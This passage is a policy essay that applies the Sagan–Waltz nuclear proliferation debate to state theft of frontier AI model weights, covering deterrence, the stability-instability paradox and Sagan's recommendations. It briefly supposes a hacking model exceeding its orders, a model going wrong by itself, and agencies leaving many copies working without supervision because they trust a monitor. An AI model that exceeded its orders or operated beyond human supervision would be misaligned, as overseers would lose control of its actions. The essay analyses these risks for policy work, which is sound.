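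The first failures with AI might do much less damage. If an agency lost a data center, or its model exposed a spying operation, the country would survive and could learn from it. This helps the optimists, since Sagan thinks organizations learn mainly from failure. But it also weakens their main argument, because Waltz relied on a disaster so obvious that anyone could foresee it, and an agency head who expects nothing worse than embarrassment has much less reason to be careful. It is still unclear how much a stolen model resembles a weapon.

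Cimbala objects to comparing the international system to a market, because a single firm can't change the market it competes in, while the strongest states largely make the international system. Napoleon and Hitler did not treat that system as a constraint. He also thinks that leaders' perceptions affect how states respond to the balance of power. If so, the same theft could lead one president to protest and another to order a strike. That is a reason to look inside the state, at its leaders as much as its armed forces.

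### How well do the replies to Sagan carry over?

Waltz denied that avoiding a catastrophic war depends on civilian control. In 1981 he saw no reason to think that such control was secure in the Soviet Union, where officers sometimes sat in the Politburo, and he noted that China had fused its military and civilian branches. Yet neither country had used a nuclear weapon. In his account, deterrence works by frightening people, including generals. This argument applies well to open war between China and the United States over a stolen model, but poorly to covert sabotage or a badly tested model, which would frighten the people responsible far less.

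His explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons carries over even less well to AI models. President Kennedy speculated in 1963 that fifteen to twenty countries might be able to deploy nuclear weapons by 1975. Waltz, in *Waltz Responds*, counted only nine nuclear states decades later and argued that most countries feel secure enough without the bomb. But a country that feels secure may still want a frontier model for its businesses and laboratories. Sagan, in *Sagan Responds*, answered that Waltz exaggerates how much peace nuclear weapons bring.

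David Karl tested the two theories on the rivalries between China and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. Knopf reports that Karl thought the Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969 should have been an easy case for the pessimists, and that South Asia was where the optimists were least likely to be right. Neither rivalry produced a full-scale war. Devin Hagerty, who studied the Indian and Pakistani crises of 1986–87 and 1990, called it an ironclad law that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another. Less than a year after his book came out, India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, where at least 1,000 people died.

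Sagan uses some of the same crises as evidence for his own side. He looks mainly at what officers recommended, whereas Karl and Hagerty look at what happened, so all three could be right. For the same reason, years without a war over stolen weights would be weak evidence about the advice governments had received.

Karl's dissertation, *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?* (1996), is only cautiously optimistic. He found that nuclear weapons do restrain states, but that in South Asia they seem to have promoted low-level warfare. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which small attacks feel safer when both sides trust that neither will risk a big war. Pakistani officials thought their nuclear weapons would keep India from using its larger army, so they went on supporting insurgents in Kashmir. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, Indian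 officials used the same reasoning to argue that they could safely strike militants inside Pakistan. Waltz has since accepted that nuclear states may fight limited wars, though he insists that fear of escalation will keep those wars limited.

The stability-instability paradox may be the most useful idea in this literature for thinking about stolen AI. If Washington and Beijing both trust nuclear weapons to prevent a major war, both may feel freer to use their models for hacking and sabotage. The optimists could then be right that major war is unlikely even if the agencies behave from day to day as Sagan expects.

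Jordan Seng argued in 1997 that minor nuclear states have an advantage in controlling their weapons, because a small force is simpler to command and easier to hide. A stolen model used for espionage fits this description, since sixteen chips and a small team would be easy to hide and a ruler could know everyone involved by name. But a small staff does not make the model simpler. Most of the complexity that worried Charles Perrow would be inside the weights, and a handful of people could set a hundred copies working overnight. Seng's argument is more reassuring about disloyal officers than about a model that goes wrong by itself, and it stops applying once the agency moves to large-scale research.

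A critic writing in 2016 granted that nuclear weapons have led to conflict, but only in one way and for a limited time. The critic argued that preventive strikes on nuclear facilities had been rare, would have happened even without the nuclear programs, and had not escalated. The last claim looks weaker since the 2026 war with Iran, which reached data centers in the Gulf. The claim that the strikes would have happened anyway still deserves attention. The United States and China might fight over Taiwan even without a theft of AI models. If they bombed each other's data centers during that war, the bombing would not show that a theft had caused the war.

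The same critic thought that Sagan's account of accidents leaves out what political leaders were trying to do. Three of Sagan's near-accidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis, which began because Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. A misread test tape is far more dangerous during a crisis like that than in a quiet week. Likewise, a hacking model that exceeded its orders would be more dangerous during a blockade of Taiwan than in an ordinary month, when it would probably cause a diplomatic protest. The comparison is imperfect, because a faulty model could spread damage across many networks even without a crisis.

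According to the 2016 critique, leaders also become less aggressive as they gain experience with nuclear weapons. Experience with AI would be harder to gain, because a bomb behaves much as it did ten years earlier, but an agency that stole a new model every year or two would have to keep learning what its latest one might do.

Knopf replies to all the optimists that being right most of the time is not enough. He quotes Peter Feaver, who noted that a theory that correctly predicted peace 99.5 percent of the time would be a triumph of social science but would still leave a serious danger. If each crisis independently had a 0.5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 100 crises would be 39 percent. A single failure with a stolen model would probably do less harm than a nuclear war, so people could reasonably tolerate a higher failure rate. But a hacking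 agency takes risks every day, while serious nuclear crises have come years apart.

### Civilians who race or order strikes

Sagan allowed that civilians could rationally choose a preventive attack, but he expected them to be more careful than military officers. That expectation is weaker now because elected civilians ordered the recent strikes on Iran and a civilian defense secretary put speed ahead of caution at the Pentagon.

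They do less to weaken the organization theory behind it, which also applies to companies. Brundage points out that in 2025 the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that the company might relax its safeguards if competitors did. He adds that outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes some of the change to better testing and some to competition. Companies can also show restraint, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

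Kreps has a related worry that private developers may follow different timetables from their governments, so a company's misstep could set off an escalation that no government had chosen.

A wider theory that finds bias in soldiers, politicians and companies alike risks predicting trouble everywhere, which would make it useless. Sagan's phrase about checks and balances suggests narrowing the theory to whether someone outside an organization can see its plans, object to them and be heard. If those checks are what matter, civilians without them should do about as badly as generals without them, and generals who face them should do fairly well. The finding that civilian dictators with personal power are among the most belligerent rulers supports this version. Evidence that secretive, unchecked agencies handled dangerous technology as safely as open ones would count against it.

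Even this wider theory would miss a danger that The National Interest's review emphasizes. The reviewer thinks Sagan concedes too much, because his argument implies that nuclear weapons would be harmless if every country managed them well. In a dispute between nuclear states, the side more willing to run risks tends to win, so each has a reason to push a little further and hope the other gives way. Even with well-run agencies and sound advice from every officer, two governments that each felt sure the other would never fight over a data center could take sabotage too far.

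### What Sagan recommended

Sagan's first recommendation was to keep trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. For AI, that mostly means making weights harder to steal.

He also wanted more persuasion, based on the risks to governments considering a bomb rather than the harm to the United States. He wrote that these governments needed to hear that a bomb would make them a target, that a survivable force would be hard to build, and that accidents might follow. The same approach might work on a ruler thinking about stealing a model, who could be told that the copy may have faults its developer has since repaired and that the agency running it may conceal what goes wrong. A ruler who already distrusts the security services might take that seriously. But the warning would come from the country with the most to lose from the theft, and the model's published test scores would make stealing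 it very attractive.

Sagan thought the most important step against preventive war was to encourage civilian control of the military with proper checks, though he doubted that encouragement from abroad would work. Such encouragement can do even less in China, where the generals already obey Xi. An American president could follow the advice more easily at home, by showing the State Department any plan for responding to the theft of an AI model.

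Sagan considered having the United States share warning systems and operating practices to make new arsenals less vulnerable. He doubted this would happen, because American officials would worry about appearing to accept proliferation and foreign officers would not want to reveal their weaknesses. The obstacles are worse with a stolen model, since the thief would have to admit the theft and discuss its data centers with the country most likely to bomb them. Karl Mueller includes technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that might make a rival less inclined to attack AI projects. Such an agreement might also reduce the temptation to steal if it were offered before a theft, but Washington would be giving away some of what it was trying to protect.

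Sagan had more hope for sharing safety measures, such as secure storage, safer weapon designs and ways of screening staff. Safety measures are easier to share for AI, because researchers publish much of their safety work and a thief can use it without admitting the theft.

Sagan added the condition that the help should not make the weapons readier for use. That condition is hard to apply to AI, because training a model to keep to its instructions during a long task makes it safer but also more dependable at hacking.

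He also warned that help with safety could backfire if it convinced new nuclear states that they could run large arsenals on high alert. A good published monitor might similarly persuade an agency to leave a thousand copies of a model working unsupervised. Publishing detailed accounts of how models have failed carries less of this risk, because these accounts give an agency reasons for caution as well as technical lessons.

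Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military AI recognizable. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. An agency that ran a stolen model in secret would not have that reason to comply, although a company that hosted the model for it might.

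Sagan's boldest suggestion was that the United States and Russia should become more like some of the new nuclear states, which kept a few weapons in pieces, stored them away from the missiles and aircraft, and left civilians in charge of the warheads. A government could similarly keep an AI model that plans cyberattacks disconnected from the networks it would attack, and give a separate office control of the connection. Commanders who want to seize the initiative would object to the delay. But Washington could do this with its own models without the cooperation that Sagan expected other states' organizations to refuse.
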